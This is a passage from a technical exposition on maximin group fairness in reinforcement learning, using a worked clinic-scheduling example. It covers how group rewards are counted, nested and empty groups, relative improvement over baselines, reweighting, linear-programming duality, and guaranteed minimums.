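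Counting reward this way can favour a policy that leaves people worse off than they could be. Suppose an agency supports a low-income household for five years. A year on a low income yields a reward of 1, and a year on a middle income yields 3. At the end of any year, the agency can provide training that permanently moves the household to a middle income. Training after the first year gives a total reward of 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, but only 1 counts for the low-income group. If the two groups are low-income and middle-income households, the maximin policy trains the household after the third year with probability 1/4 and after the fourth with probability 3/4. Each group then has an expected return of 3.75, so the household's expected total is 7.5 instead of 13.

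Wen and colleagues avoid this by assigning people to the group in which they start. Their exact algorithm also assumes that nobody changes group, so the starting and current groups are always the same. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) likewise assumes that memberships stay constant during training. If memberships can change, the designer can add the starting group to each state's description and mark states by that. The household's whole return then counts towards the group that started with a low income, and the agency trains the household after the first year. This makes the problem larger, since each state can have as many copies as there are starting groups.

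Groups fixed at the start miss people who become poor later, since a household that begins with a middle income is still counted as middle-income after losing its earnings. Marking households by current income is no better here, because a newly poor household's reward is added to the low-income group's return and raises it. If the designer wants the policy to prevent poverty, the reward itself has to be lower for a household while it is poor.

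### Raw sums and sums per member

The group return V^g is a raw sum, and a raw sum takes no account of how many people share it. Eaton and colleagues' test problem shows what this does for a small group. A learner moves around a network whose nodes form three groups according to their number of connections. One group has a single node, where each step yields 0.2. Eaton and colleagues require every group to receive at least 0.04 per step on average, so the learner has to spend a fifth of all its steps at that one node. The policy they found visits the other nodes almost evenly. (Their "average reward" divides each return by the length of the episode. This is the same number for every group, so it does not correct for size.)

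The obvious correction is to divide by the number of members n_g:

V^g(π) / n_g = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a) · g(s) / n_g

If the policy cannot change n_g, dividing by it keeps the group's reward linear in occupancy, because each reward is only multiplied by a constant. Killian and colleagues confirm that the maximin objective needs no other adjustment for group size. Salem, Tate and Eidenbenz (2024), in *Expected Maximin Fairness in Max-Cut and other Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, define the objective with and without the division. They note that the division can be built into the measure of benefit, and that other divisors may suit some problems better. For example, a health planner could divide by the number of residents with diabetes.

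Maximising the lowest return per member is the same as finding the largest c for which some policy satisfies

V^g(π) ≥ c · n_g for every group g.

Each group's guaranteed minimum is therefore proportional to its size. If c is 0.002, a group of 1,000 people must receive at least 2 and a group of 50,000 at least 100. A designer who sets the same minimum for both groups guarantees the smaller one 50 times as much per person. When rewards cannot be negative, minimums of zero are always achievable, but higher ones may conflict with one another.

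Dividing each group's return by its size doesn't change which policy maximises Nash welfare, the product of the returns, because it divides the product by the same constant under every policy. Killian and colleagues found that Nash welfare strongly favours small groups when sizes differ. They correct for this by resampling the members to simulate groups of equal size, computing an allocation for those groups, and scaling it back to the original sizes. Without this correction, the clinic's equal split under Nash welfare would stay the same even if one district had 500 residents and another 50,000.

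### The mean per visit

Sometimes no fixed size is available. A bank may know how many people applied for loans but not how many were put off by earlier refusals. The designer can then divide by the expected number of visits to the group's states:

M^g(π) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a) · g(s) / Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · g(s)

In Wen and colleagues' exact model, this is the same as dividing by a fixed size, because nobody changes group and each group's share of steps is therefore fixed at the start. In the clinic example, the policy chooses the visits, so the mean per visit is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the policy. Such a ratio is generally not linear in occupancy.

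A designer can still find the best policy by testing one target at a time. If the group receives any visits, the denominator is positive, and multiplying both sides of M^g(π) ≥ c by it gives

Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · (r(s,a) − c) · g(s) ≥ 0.

For a fixed c this inequality is linear in occupancy, so checking whether some policy meets the target for every group is a linear problem. A policy that meets one target also meets every lower one, so the designer can find the best value of c by bisection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first test is c = 0.5. If some policy meets this target, the best value is at least 0.5, and otherwise it is lower. Each test halves the remaining range, which is less than 0.001 wide after ten tests. The designer also has to require a minimum number of visits to each group, because a group with no visits makes both sides of the inequality zero and so satisfies it for every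 c.

Xu and colleagues use a more general ratio, the long-term benefit rate. It divides what a group receives over the whole episode by what it needed or asked for, such as loans approved by applications made. Their example shows why both quantities must be summed over the episode before dividing. A bank first receives 1 application from a blue group and 100 from a red group, and refuses them all. It then receives 100 blue applications and 1 red one, and approves them all. The groups have equal approval rates in each period (0 per cent, then 100 per cent), but over both periods the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applications and 1 of 101 red ones.

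Comparing the rates period by period would also affect which red applicant gets the single loan. Approving one of the first 100 would create a gap in both periods, while approving the lone applicant in the second period would create none, so a bank that wanted to look fair would favour the lone applicant. The ratio of totals is 1/101 whichever applicant gets the loan.

The mean per visit has two serious weaknesses as a measure of how a group fares. First, it can fail to reflect how much the group receives in total. In the three-district example, each district's mean per visit is its reward per step, so the lowest mean is 0.1 for every timetable that visits all three districts, even if the clinic stops in A for only one step.

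A policy can also raise the mean by avoiding the group's harder cases. Suppose a clinic sees four patients from a group whose treatment yields 0.9 each and four whose treatment yields 0.3 each. The group's total is 4.8 and its mean is 0.6. If the clinic stops seeing the harder patients, the total falls to 3.6 but the mean rises to 0.9. Maximising the raw sum can still favour easy patients when seeing a hard one means not seeing an easy one, but it gives no reason to turn a patient away and do nothing instead.

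Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio does not reflect the size of its denominator, and show that their method still works with extra terms that control that size. In the vaccination problem, the ratio is the number of vaccinations a group receives divided by its number of new infections, so two groups can have equal ratios while many people in both fall ill. For a clinic, the simplest safeguards are a minimum on the raw sum and a separate group for patients who are hard to treat. The per-member count is usually better when group sizes are known, because turning people away does not make the group smaller.

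### Nested and empty groups

Groups often contain other groups. Rural women, for example, belong to the larger groups of women and rural residents. Suppose that every state in group g also belongs to a larger group k. Then k(s) − g(s) is never negative, and

V^k(π) − V^g(π) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a) · (k(s) − g(s)) ≥ 0

as long as rewards are not negative. The smaller group never has the higher raw return, whatever the policy. Under raw sums, a designer can therefore delete any group that contains another group on the list without changing the maximin objective.

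If the list consists of A, B and their intersection, only the intersection matters. Maximising the lowest group return is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the intersection's reward, although in general no single reward can express the lowest group return. If the list also allows negations, such as "in A but not in B", the objective depends only on the smallest groups, or cells, of which two attributes produce four. Every larger group is made up of cells, and its return is at least as high as that of each of them.

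Suppose we divide one unit of reward among 100 people. Forty are in neither A nor B, 30 are only in A, 20 are only in B, and 10 are in both. The table shows how much each of these four sets of people receives under the maximin objective.

| Groups on the list | Count | Neither (40 people) | Only A (30) | Only B (20) | Both (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four cells | Raw sum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
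| The four cells | Per member | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A, B, and both | Raw sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, and both | Per member | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 to 1 |
| A, not A, B, not B | Raw sum | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With raw sums of reward for the four cells, a person in the smallest cell gets 0.025 and a person in the largest gets 0.00625, a quarter as much. Counting reward per member gives everyone 0.01.

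When the list contains only A, B and their intersection, maximising the lowest raw sum gives all the reward to the ten people in both groups, because any reward that goes elsewhere lowers the intersection's return. Dividing each group's return by its size hardly helps. If the total reward is 1, group A's 40 members can average at most 1/40, and only if all the reward goes to them. For B's 30 members to average the same, they need 0.75 of the reward, which must go to the people in both groups because giving any to the rest of B would take it from A. The 60 people outside A get nothing. This happens because the list has no separate group for the people who are only in B or for those in neither group.

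The last row shows the opposite mistake. If the list has A, B and their complements but no intersections, the highest possible minimum is 0.5. One way to reach it is to give half the reward to people only in A and half to people only in B. All four groups on the list then receive 0.5, but the ten people in both A and B receive nothing. Other solutions, such as giving half to people in both groups and half to people in neither, score equally well. Eaton and colleagues include intersections because treating each racial group and each gender fairly does not guarantee fair treatment of their combinations.

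If every combination of attributes counts as a group, some groups may be empty, and an empty group has a return of 0 under every policy. If rewards cannot be negative, the lowest group return is always 0, and every policy is optimal, including one that helps nobody. The same happens if a group has members but no policy can reach or benefit them. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are 1,048,576 combinations, so in a city of 100,000 people more than nine in ten combinations are empty. Even one such group makes the plain objective useless and rules out any positive guaranteed minimum that applies to all groups.

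Salem and colleagues assume that no group is empty. A designer can ensure this by deleting the empty cells, although finding them takes some care when there are too many to list. Separate minimums proportional to group size handle empty groups automatically, because an empty group's minimum is c × 0 = 0. They also make the constraints on larger groups matter again. For example, if the minimum is 0.1 for the intersection and 0.4 for A, and the intersection receives only its minimum, the policy must earn another 0.3 for A.

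These results depend on non-negative rewards. If a state can have a negative reward, a larger group may have a lower return than a smaller one inside it. Adding a large enough constant to every reward removes the negative values. In ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed-length episodes, this is harmless because it raises every policy's return equally. With groups, it raises V^g by the constant times the expected number of visits to the group's states, so it rewards the policy for visiting a group whether or not the visits do any good.

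### Measuring from a baseline

So far the objective has compared what groups receive. It can instead compare how much a group gains over a baseline policy, how far it falls short of the best that any policy could do for it, or what fraction of its possible gain it achieves. Let b_g be the group's return under the baseline, and V*_g the highest return that any policy could give it. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose maximising the lowest fraction. They study a single predictor that serves several groups, and they measure reductions in error. With rewards, the relative improvement is

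ρ_g(π) = (V^g(π) − b_g) / (V*_g − b_g).

The fraction is 0 at the baseline and 1 when the group gets the most reward it could. Both b_g and V*_g are fixed before the search for a policy begins, so the fraction is a linear function of occupancy plus a constant. Finding V*_g requires solving one ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each group, which is practical for a handful of groups but not for every intersection of 20 attributes.

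A small example from Killian and colleagues shows how the four measures differ. Two groups share two units of a resource. Without any of it, group 1 has a return of 1 and group 2 has a return of 4. Each unit adds 2 to group 1's return or 4 to group 2's, so the highest possible returns are 5 and 12. Killian and colleagues hand out whole units, but the comparison is clearer if units can be split. Each measure again sets a separate minimum for every group, and the designer looks for the largest achievable c, or the smallest for the shortfall.

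| What the objective compares | Minimum for V^g | Units for group 1 | Units for group 2 | Return of group 1 | Return of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reward | c | 1.83 | 0.17 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Gain over baseline | b_g + c | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 6.67 |
| Relative improvement | b_g + c(V*_g − b_g) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Shortfall from own best | V*_g − c | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 |

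Absolute reward favours the group that starts with less. Gain over the baseline does not depend on the starting point and favours the group that benefits less from each unit. Shortfall favours the group with more to gain, which in this case is also the better-off group. Relative improvement gives each group half of its possible gain.

Han and colleagues' main argument for relative improvement is that the same absolute change can matter much more to one group than to another. They used 2018 survey data to predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages. Knowing a worker's age could reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest shortfall gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement and white workers −74 per cent, which is worse than ignoring age and predicting the average. If the possible improvement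 is 1 for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the shortfalls are 1.74 and about 1.8, which are nearly equal even though white workers were harmed and non-white workers got most of what they could. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent of their possible improvement.

Such differences are common in the data of Han and colleagues, who compared 400 combinations of state, input feature and division by race or sex. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25 per cent of each other in only 27 per cent of the combinations, and they differed by more than a factor of two in 26 per cent.

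Maximising the lowest relative improvement also keeps every group from falling below the baseline, provided that the baseline is among the available policies. The baseline has a relative improvement of 0 for every group, so the best policy's lowest relative improvement is at least 0, and no group can be below its baseline return. The same argument applies to the gain over the baseline, but not to absolute reward. Maximising the lowest absolute reward can push a well-off group below its baseline, as long as that group does not become the worst off.

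In the clinic example, with no clinic as the baseline, a district's relative improvement is its share of the 11 steps, so each district gets a third of the time. This holds even if a step in A yields only 0.001, whereas the plain maximin policy would then spend nearly the whole episode in A. If a step in A yields exactly 0, the fraction becomes 0/0, a case Han and colleagues exclude by assuming that every group can improve. A group that can improve only slightly still loosens their bound on the loss from estimating returns from data, because the bound is inversely proportional to the maximum improvement of the group that can improve least.

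Relative improvement is far from Rawls's idea because it does not compare how well off the groups are. In the two-group example, it widens the gap between them from 3 to 5. Han and colleagues call the absolute criterion "Rawlsian", and they do not present relative improvement as best for every purpose. Relative improvement suits problems where groups differ in what they can achieve and a unit of reward means something different for each. If the reward is a comparable benefit, such as months of healthy life, and the aim is to help those who have least, absolute reward per member fits that aim better.

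The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Han and colleagues recommend a simple default that is fixed in advance, such as predicting the average for everyone. They advise against a baseline that is already a compromise between groups or that cannot be improved for one group without harming another. A service's current policy may be such a baseline. Suppose the clinic has always stayed in C. District C then already has its highest possible return of 3.3, so its relative improvement is undefined. We could still compare gains over the baseline, but any step in A or B would be a loss for C, so the objective would keep the clinic in C.

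## Reweighting the reward and solving a small problem exactly

After identifying the groups and deciding how to count their reward, a designer needs to find a maximin policy. Standard algorithms cannot maximise the lowest group return directly, but they can maximise a weighted sum of group returns. The maximin problem therefore becomes a search for the right weights, although maximising the sum with those weights does not always produce a maximin policy.

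### One reward for each set of weights

Give each group g a non-negative weight λ_g, which sets how much its reward counts. The weighted sum of the group returns is

Σ_g λ_g V^g(π) = Σ_g λ_g Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a) · g(s) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a) · Σ_g λ_g g(s)

The first equality uses the definition of the group return, and the second changes the order of the sums. The factor at the end, Σ_g λ_g g(s), adds up the weights of the groups that state s belongs to. The whole expression is therefore the ordinary expected return for the reweighted reward

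r_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) · Σ_g λ_g g(s).

Suppose the clinic's groups are the residents of A, of B and of C, with a weight of 0.2 each, and rural residents, who live in A and B and have a weight of 0.4. The reweighted reward for a step is then 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.06 in A, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in B, and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in C. The best policy for these weights is to stay in B, for a reweighted return of 1.32. This equals the weighted sum of the groups' returns, since the residents of B and rural residents each get 2.2, and 0.2 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 1.32.

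For any fixed weights, then, the designer has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and can use any standard algorithm on it. The identity also holds for fractional marks. If each party has its own reward function r_i, as in Zhang and Shah's model, the reweighted reward is Σ_i λ_i r_i(s,a).

### Why no fixed reward ranks policies correctly

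Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, except in special cases, no Markovian reward ranks policies exactly as the lowest group return does. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. Every reward considered so far is Markovian, so the result applies to any set of weights.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Requiring only that a particular policy rank first would be too easy to satisfy. If that policy never randomises, a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for every other action is enough, but the designer must already know the policy to write that reward. The order of the other policies also matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

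Their first theorem concerns any ranking of policies that depends only on several returns. If a single reward R reproduces such a ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards. In the proof, two policies with the same group returns rank equally, so they must have the same return under R. Returns are linear in occupancy, so any change in occupancy that leaves every group return the same must also leave the return under R the same. By linear algebra, the return under R is therefore a weighted sum of the group returns.

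The clinic example rules out such a sum. Staying in A, staying in B and staying in C each have a lowest group return of 0, so a single reward would have to give the three policies equal returns. Picking one of them at random would then have the same return under that reward, although its lowest group return is 0.37.

Skalse and Abate give one exception, a problem in which one group has the lowest return under every policy. The designer then needs only that group's reward. This happens with an empty group, or with a group that lies inside all the others when the designer counts raw sums. A second, minor exception, which they do not list, occurs when the groups' returns always rise and fall together. For example, if group 1 gets x and group 2 always gets 0.5x + 1, group 1 is worse off when x is below 2 and group 2 is worse off when x is above 2. Ranking policies by the minimum still gives the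 same order as ranking them by either group's return.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a planner maximises expected utility and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A designer who insists on one fixed reward is in much the same position, and can choose only the weights in a utilitarian sum. This conclusion does not apply to the maximin objective, because it is not an expected utility. It ranks the random draw above each of the three policies in the draw, which no expected utility can do.

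Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, similarly show that no reward that stays the same over time can express a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of occupancy. This class includes maximising a total under constraints. It also includes the maximin objective, because the negative of the lowest group return is a convex function of occupancy.

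### Weights that expose the worst-off group

The difficulty goes away if the weights can respond to the policy. Suppose someone sees the policy first and then picks weights that make the weighted sum as low as possible. If the weights have to sum to 1, the weighted sum is an average of the group returns and cannot be below the lowest of them. Putting all the weight on the worst-off group makes it exactly equal to the lowest. Therefore

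min_g V^g(π) = min_λ Σ_g λ_g V^g(π).

The 4-4-3 timetable, for instance, gives the districts 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and putting a weight of 1 on A lowers the weighted average to 0.4.

The maximin problem is now a game between two players. The learner picks a policy to make the weighted sum high, and the regulator replies with weights that make it low. If the regulator has to move first, the learner knows the weights and simply solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the learner does at least as well in this version. If v* is the highest lowest group return that any policy can achieve, then for every set of weights that sum to 1,

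v* ≤ max_π Σ_g λ_g V^g(π).

For any set of weights, the best reweighted return is an upper limit on the return that any policy can guarantee the worst-off group. With equal weights, the clinic's best reweighted return comes from staying in C and is 3.3/3 = 1.1, so no policy can give all three districts more than 1.1.

With the best weights, the limit is exactly v*, so the order of play makes no difference:

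max_π min_λ Σ_g λ_g V^g(π) = min_λ max_π Σ_g λ_g V^g(π).

Eaton and colleagues rely on Sion's minimax theorem for this. It applies because each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice.

There is also a direct argument. Any blend of two possible occupancies is also possible, and group returns are linear in occupancy, so the achievable combinations of group returns form a convex set. The combinations in which every group gets more than v* form another convex set, and by the definition of v* the two sets do not overlap. A flat boundary can always separate two such sets, so some weights, not all zero, give every combination in the second set a weighted sum at least as large as that of any achievable combination.

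None of these weights can be negative, because the second set contains combinations in which one group's return is as large as we like, and a negative weight on that group would push the weighted sum below any achievable value. We can therefore scale the weights to sum to 1. The second set also contains combinations in which every group gets only slightly more than v*, so their weighted sum is only slightly more than v*. No achievable combination has a larger weighted sum than these, so no policy has a reweighted return above v*.

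### The linear program and its dual

When the states are few enough to list, the designer can find both the policy and the weights with a linear program. This is a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, and general-purpose software solves it reliably. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the program for problems with no last step, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Occupancies discount visits in the same way. For group returns, their program is

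maximise c, subject to

Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a) · g(s) ≥ c for every group g,

Σ_a d(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) · d(s,a) for every state s′,

d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The unknowns are the occupancies and the number c. The objective no longer contains a minimum, because the largest c that satisfies the first line is the lowest group return. The second line requires the flow into each state to equal the flow out of it, where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. For episodes of fixed length, the designer can add the step number to each state's description and set γ to 1. To compare returns per member or gains over a baseline, the designer only needs to replace c in the first line with c · n_g or b_g + c, respectively.

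Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the first. Here the unknowns are a weight λ_g for each group and a value v(s) for each state. To derive the dual, multiply each constraint by its unknown, add the results to c and collect terms:

c + Σ_g λ_g (V^g − c) + Σ_{s′} v(s′) · [ μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a) − Σ_a d(s′,a) ]

= Σ_s μ(s) v(s) + c · (1 − Σ_g λ_g) + Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · [ r_λ(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s) ]

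If d and c satisfy the constraints and the weights are not negative, the first line is at least c, because the group terms are not negative and the flow terms are zero. The largest value of the second line, over every c and every non-negative d, is therefore an upper limit on the lowest group return. This value is infinite if the weights do not sum to 1, because c can be any number, or if any of the square brackets is positive, because d(s,a) can be as large as we like. Otherwise it is Σ_s μ(s) v(s). The dual looks for the smallest such limit:

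minimise Σ_s μ(s) v(s), subject to

v(s) ≥ r_λ(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a,

Σ_g λ_g = 1 and λ_g ≥ 0 for every group g.

When the weights are fixed, the dual is the standard linear program for ordinary reinforcement learning, and v(s) is the best reweighted return available from state s. The full dual is therefore the regulator's problem of choosing the weights that make the learner's best reweighted return as low as possible. A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value whenever that value is finite, which proves again that the order of play makes no difference.

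Park and colleagues also prove that the best reweighted return is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. For any one policy, the reweighted return is linear in the weights, and the best return is the maximum of these linear functions. Because the function is convex, any local minimum found by a search over weights is also the global minimum. But the minimum usually lies where two or more policies tie for the best return, which makes it hard to get a policy from the weights.

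### The clinic's best timetable

Travel takes no time in the three-district example, so only the number of steps in each district matters. The constraints reduce to

0.1·d(A) ≥ c, 0.2·d(B) ≥ c, 0.3·d(C) ≥ c and d(A) + d(B) + d(C) = 11.

Giving every district a return of at least c takes at least 10c steps in A, 5c in B and 10c/3 in C, or 55c/3 steps in total. With only 11 steps, c can be at most 33/55 = 0.6. The clinic reaches this limit by spending 6 steps in A, 3 in B and 2 in C, which gives each district 0.6. The lowest return is therefore 50% higher than the 0.4 from the 4-4-3 timetable. The total return is 1.8, compared with 3.3 for staying in C.

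For the dual, let v be the highest reweighted reward for a single step in any district. Then 0.1·λ_A, 0.2·λ_B and 0.3·λ_C are all at most v, so the weights are at most 10v, 5v and 10v/3. The weights sum to 1, so v is at least 3/55. Weights of 6/11 for A, 3/11 for B and 2/11 for C reach this minimum, so the dual's value over 11 steps is 11 · 3/55 = 0.6.

With these weights, a step in any district gives a reweighted reward of 3/55, so every policy has a reweighted return of 0.6. This return is a weighted average of the group returns, so the lowest group return cannot exceed 0.6. The 6-3-2 timetable reaches that bound, so no policy does better.

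A group's weight also shows how much the lowest return would rise per unit of outside help to that group. If a visiting nurse gave A's residents a reward of 0.1, and the designer counted it, the clinic could shift a little time from A to the other districts and raise the lowest return by 6/11 × 0.1, or about 0.055. The same help in C would raise it by only 0.018. The weights match the shares of time (6, 3 and 2 steps out of 11) only because the districts are separate groups and travel is free.

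The groups will not always end up equal. Park and colleagues describe equal returns as the typical solution, but note that this fails when no efficient policy makes the returns equal. In one of their test problems, a maze contains one object of the first type and three of the second. Collecting everything is best for both objectives, even though the two totals differ. Similarly, if the site in A closes after 4 steps, A cannot get more than 0.4. The regulator then puts all the weight on A and none on B and C, because B and C can easily be kept above the minimum.

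The two orders of play give the same value because the learner can blend policies. Suppose the operator had to park in one district for the whole episode and could not choose the district at random. The lowest group return would then always be 0, but the upper limit from the weights would still be 0.6, because the best of the three remaining policies is worth at least that much under any weights.

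### The right weights and the wrong policy

Suppose the operator runs a standard algorithm with the optimal weights, 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Every policy is optimal for the reweighted reward, so the algorithm may well return "always stay in A". District A then gets 1.1, and the reweighted return is 6/11 × 1.1 = 0.6, which is the correct maximin value. But B and C get nothing, so the lowest group return is 0.

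Adjusting the weights does not help, as the next table shows.

| Weights on A, B, C | Reweighted reward per step in A, B, C | Optimal policies | Reweighted return | Lowest group return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.033, 0.067, 0.100 | Stay in C | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.050, 0.060, 0.060 | Any split between B and C | 0.66 | 0 |
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 0.055, 0.055, 0.055 | Every policy | 0.60 | 0 to 0.6 |
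| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.060, 0.050, 0.045 | Stay in A | 0.66 | 0 |

The 6-3-2 timetable visits all three districts, so it can be optimal only if a visit to any of them earns the same weighted reward. But then every other timetable is optimal too, so no choice of weights makes the timetable the operator wants the only optimal one.

Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single state and three actions, which give two objectives rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The optimal weights are 1/2 each, so the weighted rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. A standard algorithm will always pick the first action or always pick the second, and one objective gets nothing. The maximin policy chooses between these two actions with equal probability, which gives each objective an average of 1.5 per step. The weights rule out the third action, which looks the fairest but gives each objective only 1, whereas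 in the clinic example they don't rule out any action.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a patrol task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent achieves this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

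The reweighted reward in this task is 1 at the base and a separate weight in each region. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best to return to the base at every opportunity, which takes up half its time. If either weight is above 1, it does best to settle in the region with the larger weight. The desired policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, and then every policy is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions to a constrained problem are among the policies that are optimal for the right weights, but other policies can be optimal for those weights too.

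The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why we should expect such ties. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in some constrained problems every solution has to randomise. In those cases, the reweighted problem must have at least one optimal policy that does not solve the original problem.

The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move with probability 1/3, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays, so always playing rock is a best response. But Bob can then switch to paper and win every time. Alice can avoid being exploited only by choosing all three moves with equal probability. Similarly, staying in A is a best response to the optimal weights, but a regulator who noticed it would move all the weight to B or C. The designer therefore has to check a policy by computing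 its lowest group return, not just its reweighted return.

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), every policy that cannot be improved for one group without harming another is optimal for some set of positive weights, provided that the achievable returns form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. They do when there are finitely many states, actions and steps. The proof uses duality again. If each group's return under such a policy is set as that group's minimum, no other combination of returns meets every minimum, so the policy maximises the sum of group returns subject to the minimums. Duality then gives a non-negative multiplier m_g for each minimum, and the policy also maximises Σ_g (1 + m_g) V^g without the minimums. Each weight 1 + m_g is at least 1 and therefore positive. Many other policies may also be optimal for the same weights.

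The problem also arises with objectives other than the minimum, such as Nash welfare, where each group's implied weight is 1 divided by its return. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *FairDICE* that with these weights fixed, the weighted problem can have several solutions with different levels of welfare. In the clinic, the Nash policy gives the districts returns of 0.37, 0.73 and 1.10, so the implied weights are about 2.73, 1.36 and 0.91. A step in any district then has a weighted reward of 0.27, so every policy is again optimal for the weighted problem.

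For a small problem, we can fix this by solving the first linear program as well as its dual. The first program gives occupancies, and dividing them as usual gives a policy whose lowest group return is v*. Methods that learn by adjusting weights need another remedy, such as averaging the policies they find during learning or, as Park and colleagues do, adding a small bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation) to break the ties.

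### Total reward above a guaranteed minimum

Maximising total reward above a guaranteed minimum α also reduces to reweighting. If V^tot is the total reward, the problem is

max_π V^tot(π), subject to V^g(π) ≥ α for every group g.

Its Lagrangian adds each group's margin over the minimum, multiplied by a weight:

L(π, λ) = V^tot(π) + Σ_g λ_g (V^g(π) − α)

The weights cannot be negative, but they no longer have to sum to 1. If a policy meets every minimum, the regulator can minimise L by setting all the weights to 0, which makes L equal to the total. If a group falls short of its minimum, the regulator can make L arbitrarily low by increasing that group's weight. A learner who expects this reply will therefore choose the policy with the highest total among those that meet every minimum.

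For fixed weights, L is again the ordinary return of a single reward, which Eaton and colleagues write as

r(s,a) · (1 + Σ_g λ_g g(s)) − (α/H) · Σ_g λ_g.

Each step's reward counts once towards the total, and once more for each group in that state, multiplied by that group's weight. The last term is the same at every step, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

In their test problem, Eaton and colleagues require a minimum of 0.04 per step, which comes to 0.44 over the clinic's 11 steps. To meet it, the clinic has to spend 4.4 steps in A and 2.2 in B. The remaining 4.4 steps are best spent in C, where they yield 1.32, above the minimum. The total is 0.44 + 0.44 + 1.32 = 2.2.

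The weights that go with this solution are 2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. A step in A then pays 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, a step in B pays 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and a step in C pays 0.3, apart from the constant. The weights measure what the minimum costs. For A to get another 0.1, the clinic has to move one step there from C, and the total falls by 0.2, or twice as much. For all values of α up to 0.6, the highest possible total is

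3.3 − 2.5α,

where 2.5 is the sum of the weights. It falls from 3.3 with no minimum to 2.2 at 0.44 and 1.8 at 0.6. No policy can meet a higher minimum. Eaton and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the minimum in their own problem. The total fell and the groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal.

Eaton and colleagues cap the sum of the weights at a constant C, which they set to 25 in their experiment. If the cap is too low, the penalty won't make the learner meet the minimum. In the clinic, raising the lowest return by 0.01 lowers total reward by 0.025. If C were 2, the regulator could penalise a shortfall of 0.01 by only 0.02, so the learner would do best to accept the penalty and stay in District C for the whole episode. With any cap above 2.5, the learner meets the minimum.

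The right weights do not guarantee the right policy here either. With weights of 2, 0.5 and 0, all three districts give the same reweighted reward, so staying in C maximises it even though A and B get nothing.

We can also use the guaranteed-minimum problem to choose among maximin policies. If we set α to v*, a policy qualifies only if its lowest group return is at least v*. No policy has a lowest return above v*, so the qualifying policies are exactly the maximin policies, and the solution is the one with the highest total reward. The designer can therefore solve one linear program to find v* and then a second to maximise total reward with α = v*.

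The second program changes nothing in the original clinic, because only one division of time gives every district 0.6. If the site in A closes after 4 steps, many policies reach v* = 0.4, and the second program selects the one with a total of 2.3. When groups overlap, the second program should maximise the sum of group returns instead.

If α is set exactly to v*, a rounding error that makes it even slightly too high means no policy can meet every minimum. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee for their learning method also assumes that some policy exceeds every minimum by a margin, and at v* none does. The weights can also be arbitrarily large. With α = 0.6 in the original clinic, we can add any multiple of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 to the weights 2, 0.5 and 0, and the three districts still yield the same weighted reward. Setting the minimum to 0.59 avoids these problems. It lowers the worst-off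 district's reward by 0.01 and raises the total from 1.8 to 1.825.

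## Handling very many overlapping groups

The linear program in the last section has one constraint for each group. That works for three districts, but a designer who cares about combinations of race, gender, income and other attributes can easily have a million groups. Eaton and colleagues' main contribution is a method that never has to list the groups.

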